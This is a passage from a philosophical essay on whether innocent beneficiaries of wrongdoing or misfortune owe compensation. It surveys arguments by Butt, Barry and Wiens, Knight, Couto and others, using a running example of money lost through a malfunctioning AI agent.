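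Cases from Barry and Wiens help to show which benefits a theft might taint. Bill steals John's car, so he no longer needs his old one and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. John never owned the car Susan receives, but if he can't recover his own car or its value from Bill, he could claim Susan's through tracing, a legal method of identifying one asset as a substitute for another. In another case, John needs a replacement and buys Susan's car through an ordinary advertisement. Susan made the sale because of the theft, but she owes John nothing, because the money was the agreed price of her car.

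V's money can be traced directly to A and C, but not to B. V can claim B's takings only if the temporary lack of a competitor counts as property with a tainted title, and it is hard to see whose property that would be.

### Sustaining the harm

Barry and Wiens deny that benefiting from a harm creates a duty by itself. They think people have a strong duty not to contribute to wrongful harm, and that an innocent beneficiary can contribute to an ongoing harm by keeping the gain. If Bill gives Susan John's stolen car, she has played no part in the theft, but John remains without his car for as long as she keeps it.

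A beneficiary can prolong a wrongful harm in two ways. One is to keep an item, or an amount of value, that the victim has a claim to. The other is to keep a material benefit that came from an unfair advantage, meaning an advantage that a social practice or institution gives someone in violation of another person's claims on it.

Their example of the second is a law firm whose working environment makes it harder for women to get promoted. A man who gets promoted may know nothing about this, and no particular woman may be able to prove that she would have had his job. He has nothing to return to anyone. Barry and Wiens still think he owes the women something, perhaps a willingness to compete for the post again under fair rules. An unfair advantage alone does not create a special duty. If a university discriminates against women, a man who applies and is rejected has had an unfair advantage,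 but he has no such duty because he gained nothing from it.

The duty lasts until the victim's claim is resolved. If John gets full compensation from Bill, Susan can keep what Bill gave her, even though she still benefits from the theft. If the government compensates John instead, Susan may owe the government. Until John is compensated, what Susan must do depends on the benefit and the wrong. She might have to return property, pay compensation or work for reform.

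Barry and Wiens also discuss a beneficiary who has spent the money on a holiday. In their version of the driveway case, you had saved $2,000 to repave your drive. A forged note says that your new drive is a gift from a friend, so you spend the savings on a holiday with your partner. They think you still owe your neighbour something, because it would be wrong for him to bear the entire loss. You might owe whatever the holiday would have been worth to you if you had already spent $2,000 on the driveway. For A's $20,000 holiday, this might be much less than $20,000, since A would not otherwise have gone, but probably more than nothing.

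This account works well for the bomb and the café, because the two business partners are not keeping anything from the wounded. It has more trouble with a case much like Jennifer's. Hank steals Wanda's car, so she misses a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. Barry and Wiens suggest that Brent should at least agree to fresh interviews, because everyone has a claim that others not obstruct a fair hiring process.

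That answer seems to stretch their test. Hank is not an institution, and Barry and Wiens assume that the employer treated both candidates fairly. If a claim against other individuals is enough, V could say that everyone has a claim to trade without obstruction, and B might owe something. Barry and Wiens accept that similar disputes will arise in business. For example, one company might buy a competitor and close it to win its customers, but a third company wins them instead. Whether the third company owes anything depends on what claims the consumers and the sacked employees had, and people disagree about that.

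Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland also doubt that benefit is enough. In *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014), they argue that a strong requirement to give up a gain arises only when other factors are present. On two careful accounts of beneficiaries' duties, then, the beneficiary-pays principle as defined here is false, but some innocent beneficiaries must still pay.

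### Taking unfair advantage

Thomas Pogge objects to taking advantage of injustice at its victims' expense. Barry and Wiens discuss his example of clothes made by people who work for unacceptably low wages, often in dangerous conditions. Shoppers in rich countries did not set those wages, but they pay less for the clothes because of them, and Pogge thinks they are profiting from an injustice.

For this to apply to someone who never sought a benefit, taking advantage must include simply keeping it, and Butt argues that it does. Although you did not choose to have a peacock, you can choose whether to give your neighbour the envelope. Butt accepts that actively taking such a benefit may be worse than keeping it, just as robbing a shop is worse than failing to prevent a robbery, but keeping it can still be wrong.

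Gosseries originally described the wrong as a kind of free-riding, which means enjoying something while others bear its cost, like a passenger who travels without a ticket. *Emissions historiques et free-riding* considers people whose ancestors emitted greenhouse gases. The ancestors may not have been morally responsible for the damage, and their descendants cannot be responsible for what happened before they were born. Gosseries argued that the descendants could still have a duty to compensate today's victims. By 2024, however, Gosseries had rejected the beneficiary-pays principle and preferred to treat climate duties mainly as a matter of fair distribution.

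On this argument, the duty begins when a beneficiary can decide whether to keep the gain. Paying up to the value of the gain should be enough, since someone who has paid for a benefit is no longer a free rider. The argument does not apply to gains that do not leave the victim worse off, such as the profits of the couple who met in the café, because the wounded would be no better off if the two had never met.

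When an AI agent's harm to one business sends its customers to a competitor, the victim's best argument against the competitor may be that it gained an unfair advantage. But the victim would have to explain why the advantage was unfair when the competitor sold the same goods at the same prices as before.

### Why wrongdoers come first

In nearly all of these examples, the wrongdoer is absent. Bill has disappeared and left no assets, and the islander who diverted the river is dead. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* takes this pattern to imply that if the wrongdoers were still around, they, not the beneficiaries, should pay.

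The obvious reason for wrongdoers to pay before beneficiaries do is that wrongdoers are at fault. Butt turns to beneficiaries when the wrongdoer is dead, lacks the means to pay, or would fall below a decent standard of living by paying. Butt also cites Onora O'Neill's view that compensation from the offender can restore the moral relationship between offender and victim. Payment from someone else can replace the money but cannot restore that relationship.

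Removing the wrongdoer from the examples also helps philosophers test whether benefit matters by itself. If the enemy were standing in the garden with £1,000, most readers would tell your neighbour to ask him for the money. However, readers then learn little from the examples about what beneficiaries owe when a wrongdoer can pay but is slow or unwilling to.

The four arguments differ on this point. If beneficiaries owe something because they should help to reverse a harm, they owe nothing once the wrongdoer has reversed it. That explains why Susan can keep Bill's gift after he has compensated John, but not why John should have to pursue Bill first. If Susan has John's actual car, she should surely return it even if Bill is present and able to pay. For the same reason, V might be entitled to ask A for V's own money without first tracking down the agent's former directors. A claim to B's extra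 custom has no such basis, so it is easier to see why anyone at fault should be pursued before B.

Butt is also reluctant to make the order absolute. A fairly minor wrong can have enormous consequences, and a third party may gain a fortune from it while the offender gains nothing or even loses money. Butt thinks it is not clear that the offender should then pay the whole bill, even if they can afford it. An AI agent could easily produce such a case. A deployer might carelessly set a spending limit too high and earn nothing from the mistake, while the agent moves millions from strangers to the holders of a claim like A's. Only the deployer would be at fault, but the claim holders would have most of the money.

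## What are the strongest objections to making innocent beneficiaries pay?

If V asked for the money back, A could answer that A never asked for it. The philosopher David Hume objected similarly when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and sent him the bill. In Butt's retelling, Hume argued in court that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go round Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners.

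### Benefits nobody asked for

Butt agrees that nobody should be able to impose a benefit on a stranger and then sue for payment. But Hume's contractor chose to do the work and hoped to profit from it, while V had no choice. Paying uninvited contractors would encourage more uninvited repairs, whereas compensating victims would not encourage people to get themselves robbed.

A more general version of the objection is that people acquire special duties to others only through their own voluntary acts, such as making a promise or wrongly injuring someone. Butt tests this with an example from the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy. A man is sitting beside a swimming pool when a child starts to drown in it. He could pull the child out with one hand, but he goes on with his drink. Most people think he had a duty to act, although he never agreed to look after anyone.

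Murphy thought the man violated nobody's rights but was still "a piece of moral slime". Butt uses this judgement to offer sceptics a weaker claim, the Modified Beneficiary Principle. Under this principle, people can be blameworthy for failing to give up, as compensation, a benefit they involuntarily received from a wrong. Some libertarians could accept this principle because they object only to duties that others may enforce.

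The weaker principle may not persuade many people, because blaming someone for keeping money implies that they should have handed it over. Butt concedes that, enforcement aside, the two principles differ largely in wording. A sceptic who sees nothing wrong with keeping the price of the peacock will reject both. The drowning child example does show that some duties don't need consent, but there a child's life is at stake and the rescuer gives up nothing, so it doesn't follow that receiving $60,000 also creates a duty without consent.

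A related objection is that forcing beneficiaries to pay takes away some of their control over their own lives, even if it leaves them no worse off. Butt quotes Goodin's worry about "forcibly push[ing] people along their indifference curves", which join combinations of goods that a person values equally. You might be just as happy with a peacock and £1,000 less as with an unruly hedge and the £1,000, and still object that the choice should have been yours.

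Butt accepts that this matters, and gives the example of some Girl Guides who want to go camping. They clear up the park in a square, then put notes through the neighbours' doors inviting anyone who feels they have benefited to donate anonymously. It would be wrong to let the Guides sue, since some residents may have preferred the park as it was. Butt is less sure about a resident who is plainly delighted but gives nothing.

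Defenders of the principle can also appeal to autonomy, because the victim had even less choice than the beneficiary. V never decided to spend $60,000 on A, and returning the $40,000 still in the bank would not force A to buy anything. The autonomy objection is stronger for Jennifer, who may have moved house for her new job, and for B, whose staff worked to serve the extra customers. If B had to give up all $25,000, its staff would in effect have worked those hours for V. Respect for autonomy is therefore a good reason to treat cash differently from jobs and earnings, but not to let A keep everything.

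### Whether benefit does any work

Robert Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), rejects the principle that beneficiaries should pay, both for climate change and in general. He accepts that they should sometimes give up their gains. According to a passage quoted in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, there are many good reasons to do what the principle requires, but many of them do not come from the principle. Ownership explains why you must hand over the wine, and the danger of starvation explains why somebody on the island must share their crop. If every convincing case has another explanation like these, having benefited is not itself a reason to pay.

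Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, supports this objection but shares the intuition behind the principle. In Lindstad's main example, a driver deliberately runs you over so that his friend Peter will get the job you were about to win. The driver later confesses to Peter and dies in a crash, leaving nothing of value. Peter seems to owe you something, but Lindstad finds it surprisingly hard to say why Peter owes you more than any other innocent person who could help.

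Butt argued that you cannot sincerely condemn a wrong and keep its proceeds. Lindstad replies that if condemning a wrong commits people to repairing the damage, then everyone who condemns the wrong is committed, including a rich stranger who could pay more easily than Peter. Butt might answer that Peter's gain would not exist if the wrong had never happened, so wishing the wrong away means wishing the gain away too. But a woman whose father raped her mother can condemn the rape without having to regret her own existence, so condemning a wrong cannot commit us to undoing everything that followed from it.

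Lindstad has a similar reply to Barry and Wiens, who think that beneficiaries can wrongly sustain a harm. If Brent's employer would hold new interviews, Brent can resign and give Wanda back the fair chance at his job that she lost when Hank stole her car. But if the company has run into financial trouble and stopped hiring, his resignation would do nothing for her. He could send her money, but so could anyone else, and he sustains her loss only in the sense that everyone who could help her and doesn't sustains it.

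Butt answers that Peter, unlike the rich stranger, can pay you without ending up worse off than if there had been no crime. Butt still has to explain why that should matter more than how much each of them would miss the money.

A's case is easier because Lindstad accepts that people should return stolen property. But that duty comes from V's claim to the money, not from any improvement in A's life. The same was true of the wine, and it is what Huseby's objection implies.

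The peacock case is harder to explain away because Butt designed it to exclude ownership, need and fault. Anyone who thinks you should hand over the envelope needs a different reason.

### People who are equally lucky

Carl Knight raises one objection in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013). Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of brute luck, meaning the results of risks they did not deliberately take. When the topiarist cut your hedge, you had good brute luck and your neighbour had bad brute luck. That difference could be enough to explain why you should help her, whether or not your luck came from wrongdoing.

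To decide between the two views, Knight adds people whose luck had nothing to do with any wrongdoing. One is a bystander who is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but because of natural talent. The beneficiary-pays principle charges only the beneficiary, so two people who made similar choices end up unequal because of events that neither controlled. Similarly, suppose a burst pipe closes another shop in V's street, and that shop's rival gains $25,000, as B did. If only B has to pay, B can fairly object that the other rival acted no differently.

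Knight also imagines someone who has suffered as badly as the victim, but from bad luck. The victim and the unlucky person each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the injustice. The principle would give the whole gain to the victim, who would then have $20,000 while the unlucky person still had $10,000. Knight thinks it would be better for each to have $15,000. Knight does not think luck is the only thing that matters. An inequality might be acceptable if it greatly increased the total or helped the worst off, but Knight finds no such advantage here.

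One answer is that the victim is entitled to the gain and the unlucky person is not. The philosopher Todd Calder gives the example of a child who hands a friend a toy, wrongly thinking that it belongs to the friend. The friend should return it. Knight adds another child, whose toy fell out of the sky, and asks why the friend should lose a toy when the two lucky children could share the loss. Replying that the friend isn't entitled to the toy just repeats the rules of property, which may themselves be unjust.

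Knight's challenge applies to much more than the beneficiary-pays principle. Imagine that a thief takes one neighbour's bicycle and a flood carries off another's. If the police recover the stolen bicycle, few people think its owner must share it with the neighbour who lost theirs in the flood. Anyone who rejects this inequality between the neighbours also rejects a large part of corrective justice. It seems more reasonable to use taxes and public support to address luck, while letting people keep their particular claims against each other.

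This defence works only where the victim has a particular claim. Knight discusses an example by Bashshar Haydar in which one country invades another and destroys its oil facilities. The price of oil rises, and a third country earns more from its own wells. The third country never held anything that belonged to the invaded country, just as B never held anything of V's. In cases like these, the defence does little to weaken Knight's objection.

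*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, by Christian Barry and Robert Kirby, replies that luck egalitarianism sends the money to the wrong people. In the law firm that makes it harder for women to get promoted, the men who benefited should give something up on both views. But if the only problem is unequal luck, the men could meet their duty by helping anyone who is badly off through no fault of their own. Barry and Kirby think the men owe it to the women in the firm.

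That seems right, but it may be right because the firm treated those particular women unfairly and they still have a complaint. Duus-Otterström defends special duties for beneficiaries in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (2024), but concedes that it is easier to show that they should give up a gain than that they should give it to the particular victim. Giulio Fornaroli goes further in *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) and argues that the principle is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice. If so, we would need a further reason to put V ahead of other people who are just as badly off.

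### How ordinary people divide the money

Knight finds it counterintuitive to leave the unlucky person so far behind the victim. In a 2017 study that Lindstad cites, Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry tested whether other people agree. Barry has also defended duties for innocent beneficiaries, so he was not neutral.

About 50 Americans, recruited online, took part in each of four experiments, and nobody could take part in more than one. Participants read about Walter, who received $10,000 because of an injustice he had no part in. Nobody could find the people responsible. John was the victim of that injustice, while Hugh had simply had very bad luck. Both earned just enough to meet their basic needs. Participants used sliders to divide the $10,000 among Walter, John and Hugh.

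The second experiment made Hugh the victim of an unrelated injustice. The third included a victim of each kind and an unlucky person, and added that a stranger called Charles had already compensated all three in full. The fourth was similar, but said that the compensation was generous enough that they no longer minded what had happened. These were the average amounts participants gave to each person:

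| Experiment | Participants counted | Victim of the injustice Walter gained from | Victim of another injustice | Unlucky person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | $4,591 | – | $2,384 |
| 2 | 48 | $4,902 | $2,299 | – |
| 3, after compensation | 42 | $3,155 | $1,533 | $1,486 |
| 4, after fuller compensation | 47 | $3,038 | $1,643 | $1,174 |

In the first experiment, 30 of the 47 participants gave John more than Hugh. Another 13 gave some money away without favouring John, and four let Walter keep it all. This is a problem for Knight, who expected the opposite reaction to almost the same case. The second experiment is more informative, because John and Hugh had both suffered an injustice and only John's had enriched Walter. Of the 48 participants, 34 still gave John more.

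The results for victims who had already been compensated are harder to interpret. John still got the most on average, though most philosophers who defend the principle think the duty ends once the victim has recovered. But only about half of participants gave him the largest of the three shares in the third experiment, and only about a third did in the fourth.

These experiments cannot show that benefiting creates a duty, because Lindauer and Barry told participants that Walter already believed he should give some of the money away, and asked them who should receive it. They also didn't include a bystander who had the luck to get $10,000 from another source, so the experiments don't test whether Walter should pay more than such a person.

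Participants may also have assumed that the $10,000 had once been John's. Lindauer and Barry doubt this, because only three people in the first experiment gave him all of it. But Walter did receive a sum of money in the story, which makes him more like A than like B or Jennifer. People might answer quite differently if Walter ran a shop and had served John's customers.

Even a much larger study would leave the moral question open. If most people favour John, a philosopher can no longer reject the principle as contrary to common sense, but common sense could be mistaken. Lindauer and Barry accept this and say they have not settled which theory is right.

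### Contributors and people who can afford to pay

Many philosophers think that people who contributed to a harm, or people who can afford to, should pay for it. Simon Caney, who writes on climate justice, objects that if beneficiaries must pay too, it is hard to see how to divide the cost.

Barry and Kirby answer with an example from Huseby. One person carelessly causes an accident, and another deliberately fails to prevent it, though preventing it would have taken almost no effort. Nobody can say exactly how they should split the cost, but it would be odd to conclude that only one of them owes anything. If we accept several reasons for making people pay, some imprecision is unavoidable.

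Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, asks whether the principle is needed when other principles are available. Christian Baatz proposes that contributors pay first and beneficiaries cover only what contributors cannot. Beneficiaries would stop paying once the victim has been fully compensated, once they have given up their whole net gain, or once further payments would leave them without enough to live on.

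Suppose a careless former director of the company that ran the agent is found after all and can pay $90,000 of V's $130,000 loss. On Baatz's proposal, V could ask the beneficiaries for the other $40,000. A has exactly that much left. But B also gained, and none of the three limits determines how A and B should share the cost.

Heyward is more critical of theories that use benefit to limit what blameless contributors owe. Heyward argues that someone who accidentally hurts another person should do what she reasonably can to help, without first checking whether she profited. This is a good reason to make blameless contributors pay according to their means, but it does not apply to A or B, who contributed nothing. Heyward does not dispute that benefiting from an injustice can sometimes create a duty.

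Relying on ability to pay would create a different problem for V. Millions of people could afford $40,000, and V has no reason to bill one of them rather than another. A fund that taxed them all could help V, but without such a fund, benefit at least gives V some reason to bill particular people.

Knight worries that richer people could use the principle as an excuse not to pay, by pointing out that they had not gained from the injustice. Barry and Kirby describe two towns on a river. The upstream town releases toxins, and people downstream fall ill. If the toxins turn out not to have caused the illness, the upstream town owes nothing as a polluter, but it may still have to help if it is much richer. In the same way, a person who has not benefited from an injustice lacks one possible reason to pay but may have others.

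So the conflict between principles is a weak objection to the view that benefit sometimes matters, but a stronger one to the view that benefit alone determines who pays and how much.

### The comparison with strict liability

Critics also object that the principle makes people pay just because a chain of causes connects them to a harm. Couto agrees that it does, but points out that strict liability does the same. In the road accident, the blameless motorcyclist Adam is at the start of the chain and Jennifer, who got Betty's job, is at the end. If Adam can owe Betty something without being at fault, perhaps Jennifer can too.

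Couto considers two arguments for strict liability that might also support charging beneficiaries. One is that an innocent person has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is no fairer than moving it to someone else. Couto rejects this argument because it doesn't explain why the beneficiary should pay rather than any other innocent person, such as someone who shares the victim's birthday.

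Couto thinks the other argument is more promising. It holds that people can have a moral connection to a harm they blamelessly caused. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, imagines that a court sends a man called George to prison for six years for a crime he did not commit. The trial was fair and every official behaved impeccably, but George is still owed at least an apology. To find a similar connection between a harm and the people who benefit from it, Couto imagines terrorists who decide that, if they injure enough people, they will send cheques for €10,000 to ten strangers chosen at random. If you received one and later met a victim, you would probably feel that you had to give up the money or at least justify keeping it.

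A bystander might also express regret, but Couto thinks a beneficiary's regret is different. The beneficiary has a duty to express it, owes it to the victim in particular, and has to see part of her own life differently. Couto concludes that anyone who accepts this argument for strict liability has a strong, though not decisive, reason to accept the parallel argument about beneficiaries.

The parallel between Adam and Jennifer is weakest on choice. Adam chose to ride a motorcycle, which exposes other people to some risk however careful he is, while Jennifer only went to an interview. Couto replies that a person can cause harm without doing anything. For example, a jogger lost in thought might notice you sitting on a bench, be startled and fall. But hardly anyone would make you pay the jogger's medical bills, which suggests that causing harm matters less when it doesn't result from a choice.

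Couto, like Butt, says that a beneficiary can choose whether to keep the gain. But in Jennifer's case, where the gain is a job, keeping it is wrong only if she already owes Betty something, which the argument was supposed to show.

The cheque example is convincing, but it has two features that Jennifer's case lacks. The terrorists planned the payment as part of the attack, and the recipient can return the money without disrupting the rest of their life. Even in the cheque case, feeling that you must say something to the victims does not determine how much you should pay. Jennifer might visit Betty in hospital and sincerely say she is sorry about how she got the job, but Betty would still have to pay for her treatment.

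## Does the argument still hold when nobody did wrong?

Nearly every example so far has involved a wrongdoer. An enemy switched the note, Bill stole the car and terrorists posted the cheques. But in V's case, the dissolved company's directors may have taken every sensible precaution, and the AI agent may not be the kind of thing that can do wrong. If so, A has V's money although nobody wronged V in the usual sense. Most versions of the beneficiary-pays principle concern gains from wrongdoing, so they may not apply to A.

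### Four ways to lose a boat

Suppose you hire out a rowing boat on a lake. One morning the boat is lying in Ines's garden on the far shore. Otto, who also hires out boats, has earned $200 from customers who would have come to you. The boat could have got there in several ways:

- A thief took it for a joyride and dumped it, which is a blameworthy act.
- A tourist mistook it for the identical boat he had hired. He wronged you by taking it without permission, but he has a good excuse.
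- A three-year-old untied the rope while her father was taking proper care of her. She interfered with your property, but she is too young to answer for it.
- A storm snapped the rope, which is bad luck.

Ines must give the boat back in every version, because it is yours however it reached her. Whether Otto owes the $200 is less clear. Hardly anyone would ask him for it after a storm, but some defenders of the beneficiary-pays principle would after a theft.

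The AI agent that took V's money seems most like the three-year-old. Unlike a storm, it acted, since it selected a payment and carried it out, but it can't be answerable for what it did. One could object that the agent's actions count as its operator's, in which case the operator resembles the tourist, who did wrong but has an excuse. One could also object that only a responsible person can violate a right. In that case neither the child nor the storm violated your rights, and V has simply had bad luck.

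Philosophers of climate change similarly disagree about greenhouse gases that people emitted before anyone could have known the danger. García-Portela (2022) writes in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* that some think these emissions caused only "undeserved harm", while others think they could be an "objective injustice" despite the emitters' ignorance.

V may not need to settle this question to recover money from A, who is in much the same position as Ines. The question matters more for B, whose position is closer to Otto's.

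### The four arguments without a wrongdoer

Butt's main argument was that you can't sincerely condemn a wrong and keep its proceeds. That argument doesn't apply when nobody did wrong, because there is nothing to condemn. Butt tentatively suggests that a different argument could cover losses that people cause blamelessly, such as by emitting greenhouse gases in ignorance, and even losses from pure bad luck. We can still regret that someone has suffered a loss through no fault of their own. If their loss is obviously connected to our gain, it may be hard to reconcile that regret with believing that there is nothing wrong with keeping the gain.

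Butt does not say how strong this reason would be. It might create a duty, or it might only make paying the victim a kind thing to do. Butt thinks the reasons are especially strong when the loss comes from wrongdoing.

Regret seems too weak to create a duty. Suppose a runner wins a $1,000 prize because the favourite sprained an ankle on the way to the track. The winner clearly benefited from the injury and could easily send the favourite some of the money. But the winner can be sincerely sorry about the ankle and still keep the whole prize. If A owes V more than the winner owes the favourite, there must be some further difference between the two cases.

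The argument from tainted title can still hold when nobody did wrong. Goodin's version seems to require a wrongdoer, because it depends on somebody having violated another person's rights. But *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* compares tainted gains to mistaken payments, which need no wrongdoer. If you mistype an account number and send your rent to a stranger, nobody has violated your rights, but the stranger should still send it back. The transfer is defective because you never meant to make it. V never agreed to pay A either, so the argument still applies, but only to things that V has a claim to. It doesn't cover the favourite, who never had a claim to the prize.

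Barry and Wiens's argument still partly holds for the same reason. A sustains V's loss by keeping V's money, whoever or whatever sent it. They also say that someone can sustain a harm by keeping the benefits of an unfair advantage, but this requires a practice or institution that violates someone's claims, and a single malfunctioning agent is not obviously either.

The argument about unfair advantage has two versions. Pogge objects to taking advantage of injustice, so his objection doesn't apply when there was no injustice. The objection to free-riding can still apply, and Gosseries originally used it for people whose ancestors had emitted greenhouse gases innocently. A went on a holiday that V paid for, which looks like free-riding even if nobody planned it. B looks less like a free-rider, because it paid for its own staff and stock and V bore none of those costs.

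So three of the four arguments still give A a reason to pay when nobody did wrong, and none gives B much reason to.

### The fishing villages

Barry and Kirby give an example in which people owe something because of a harm nobody could have known about. Two villages depend on fish from the same river. Nobody can remember a shortage, and neither village can measure how many fish there are. For years the upstream villagers have been catching large numbers and storing them in the snow. Eventually the downstream villagers can't catch enough to live on, and both villages realise that the fish could run out.

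Barry and Kirby don't blame the upstream villagers, who had no reason to think they were doing damage. But they think the villagers should hand over some of the stored fish, and have more reason to do so than equally well-off people elsewhere. They draw the same conclusion about people who emitted greenhouse gases without knowing the harm. These emitters have an excuse, but they still contributed to a situation in which others are wrongfully harmed.

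The upstream villagers did the fishing, so they are not mere beneficiaries. Barry and Kirby therefore suggest a variation in which the villagers have left the stored fish to their descendants or given them to a neighbouring town. They think the new owners should share the fish too.

The conclusion is compelling, but two features of the example could explain it without appealing to benefit. People are going hungry, and the fish came from a river that both villages had a right to use. We can remove these one at a time. If the downstream villagers have plenty of bread and merely miss the taste of fish, the duty to share seems weaker, though it may not disappear. If the upstream villagers had raised the fish in their own pond, and a disease had emptied the river, they might still have to feed their starving neighbours, but so would anyone else with food to spare.

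We can also keep both features but remove the overfishing. Suppose a landslide drives all the fish into the upstream villagers' nets. The villagers should probably still share, because the fish came from a common river and their neighbours are hungry. If so, it makes little difference whether people or a landslide caused the shortage.

A is like the neighbouring town, because A holds something that another person has a claim to. B is more like a baker in a third village who sells extra bread because the fish have run out. The baker made those sales because of the shortage, but has none of the fish. Barry and Kirby's example gives us no reason to make the baker pay.

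### Harms that nobody could foresee

Climate engineering makes the problem more acute, because a government could act with good intentions and still cause harm that nobody predicted. One proposal is to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Svoboda and Irvine, in *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm Due to Solar Radiation*, point out that it would be hard to detect particular harms from this and to prove what caused them. They also think it is uncertain which principles should decide who pays.

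Heyward (2014), in *Benefiting from Climate Geoengineering and Corresponding Remedial Duties*, considers unforeseeable harms and proposes that a good scheme could rest on a modified version of the principle that those who use climate engineering should give up the benefits they get from it. A country that cooled its own summers and accidentally caused a drought elsewhere could then owe something even if it hadn't been careless.

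This proposal is less radical than charging A. The country in the example caused the drought, so its benefit is an extra reason to charge a party already connected to the harm. A did not start or direct the agent. A deployer who carefully launched the agent and then earned money from it would be a closer match to the country. *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering* (Willners, 2026) extends liability to greenhouse gas emitters who never used the technology, but it does so because of what they contributed, and A contributed nothing.

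Edward Page's theory of climate duties comes closer to A's case. As Heyward explains in the 2021 article on the principle, Page distinguishes "wrongful enrichment", where somebody was to blame for the injustice that produced the gain, from "unjust enrichment", where nobody need have been. Page thinks states should give up gains from unjust enrichment if there is an "unjust factor", such as an accidental but profitable trespass on the atmosphere, which Page treats as common property. On Page's account, a state need not give up more than it gained, even if the victims have not fully recovered, and it need not pay if doing so would cause great hardship.

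Page's idea of an accidental trespass fits the AI agent quite well, because the agent entered V's account without permission and A profited. Heyward objects, however, that Page uses the phrase "at the expense of" others in two senses. Sometimes the expense is the environmental damage a country suffers, and sometimes it is the country's lost opportunity to develop by burning cheap fossil fuels, as richer countries did. An argument that works for one sense may fail for the other.

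The same ambiguity could make the case against B look stronger than it is. Both A and B gained "at V's expense", but A gained $60,000 by receiving V's money, while B gained $25,000 because customers who would have gone to V went to B instead. Every successful shop gains at its rivals' expense in the way B did.

Page also gives a more general reason for charging beneficiaries, which García-Portela quotes: their benefits and the victims' disadvantages "share common origins". This can't be the whole explanation, because a storm might flatten one farmer's barn and end another farmer's drought, and the second farmer doesn't have to rebuild the barn. García-Portela notes that the principle excludes harm from natural variations in the weather. If no one has to be at fault, the principle's defenders need to explain why people owe something for gains from a blameless human activity but not for gains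 from a storm.

Gaining from an activity also differs from gaining from the damage it does. Heyward observes that writers on climate justice have concentrated on the benefits of burning fossil fuels and almost entirely overlooked the benefits that some people get from limited climate change itself. A farmer in a cold country might enjoy a longer growing season without having burned much fuel. Heyward thinks the beneficiary-pays principle might have a distinctive role here, since rules based on contribution or ability to pay would not cover these gains. B is like the farmer, because B gained from V's closure and not from anything the agent earned. If Heyward's suggestion is right, we should not dismiss gains like B's too quickly, but someone would still have to show that they are unjust.

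### The unwilling service

Bazargan-Forward's "Service Principle of Compensation" is one of the few attempts to show that benefit itself creates the duty. Under this principle, a wrongdoer who harms someone for gain also forces the victim to perform a service. The victim should receive payment for that service as well as compensation for the damage, much as someone forced to work should get wages as well as medical expenses.

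In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a pile of bricks blocks the way to a river. The wrongdoer has the bricks dumped on the victim's land, where it will cost $7,500 to dispose of them properly. A neighbour who knew nothing about the plan can now reach the river too. Suppose that access is worth $1,000 to the wrongdoer and $400 to the neighbour (these two figures are invented). The calculation is then:

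| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of repairing the damage | $7,500 |
| Value of the service to the wrongdoer | $1,000 |
| Value of the service to the neighbour | $400 |
| Total owed to the victim | $8,900 |

The wrongdoer owes $8,500, which is the cost of the damage plus the wrongdoer's own gain. The neighbour owes only $400, because the neighbour's benefit added that much to the value of what the victim was forced to provide. If the wrongdoer disappears, the neighbour still owes only $400 and the victim bears most of the loss.

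The principle counts only what Bazargan-Forward calls "non-generative" benefits. This presumably excludes wealth that the beneficiary later creates by working. In another example, a man gets into Harvard Law School because someone bribed the admissions committee to reject a better candidate, and he goes on to earn millions as a hard-working trial lawyer. It would be strange if he owed the rejected candidate all his earnings.

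Bazargan-Forward says that a person owes compensation only if they are morally responsible for adding to what the victim is owed. A sceptic could deny that the neighbour meets this condition, because the neighbour did not move the bricks or ask anyone to move them, and being made better off is not usually something a person does.

If this doubt can be answered, the principle applies to more cases than the argument from tainted title, because it doesn't require the victim to have ever owned what the beneficiary gained. V's forced closure could therefore count as a service to B, and B would then owe whatever part of the $25,000 did not come from B's own work.

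But the principle applies only where a wrongdoer is responsible for the damage, and V's case may not have one, even if A was the agent's user and had carefully instructed it to earn money by legal means. The service in Bazargan-Forward's principle is the one the victim is forced to provide, not one the wrongdoer performs for the beneficiary. A user for whom the agent was working would therefore be in the same position as a stranger who received $60,000 from it by accident. A careless user might be a wrongdoer, but would then owe compensation for the carelessness.

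The agent's purpose could matter for a different reason. Butt thinks your duty is stronger if your mother switched the note to get you a peacock, because her purpose was to benefit you. An agent told to make money for A also has a goal that A's gain fulfils. But making money for A is an innocent goal, and if the agent can't do wrong, there is no immoral plan for A to complete by keeping the money.

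We could revise the service principle so that it no longer requires a responsible wrongdoer. V's money paid for A's holiday without V's consent, whether or not anyone was to blame. In an online exchange about the duty, Bazargan-Forward explained that beneficiaries owe it to the "*specific* victims whose setback benefitted *you*", and V's setback did benefit A. But a burst pipe in V's shop would also benefit B without V's consent. If the pipe does not force V to serve B, we need to explain why an AI agent that nobody controls does.

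### The case for treating the loss as misfortune

If no one wronged V, perhaps V has suffered a misfortune, like someone whose shop is burned down by lightning. If we think the shop's owner should not bear the loss alone, we share it through insurance or public funds rather than look for people who profited from the lightning. On this view, V's claim is against everyone, and A and B should contribute no more than anyone else.

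*The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* supports part of this view. Haydar and Øverland argue that three further factors would explain why benefiting from wrongdoing sometimes differs from benefiting from simple misfortune. Their argument allows for duties to victims of injustice without giving every unlucky person a claim against whoever gained from their misfortune.

The misfortune view also avoids an arbitrary feature of the beneficiary-pays principle. Suppose the agent had sent all $100,000 to a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody can open. V would have lost the same amount, but neither A nor C would have gained anything, so V could ask only B for money. It is hard to see why V should be worse off because the agent wasted the money. Insurance could pay V the same amount in both cases.

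It could also pay for more of the loss. Even if A and B gave up everything they gained, V would receive only $85,000 of the $130,000.

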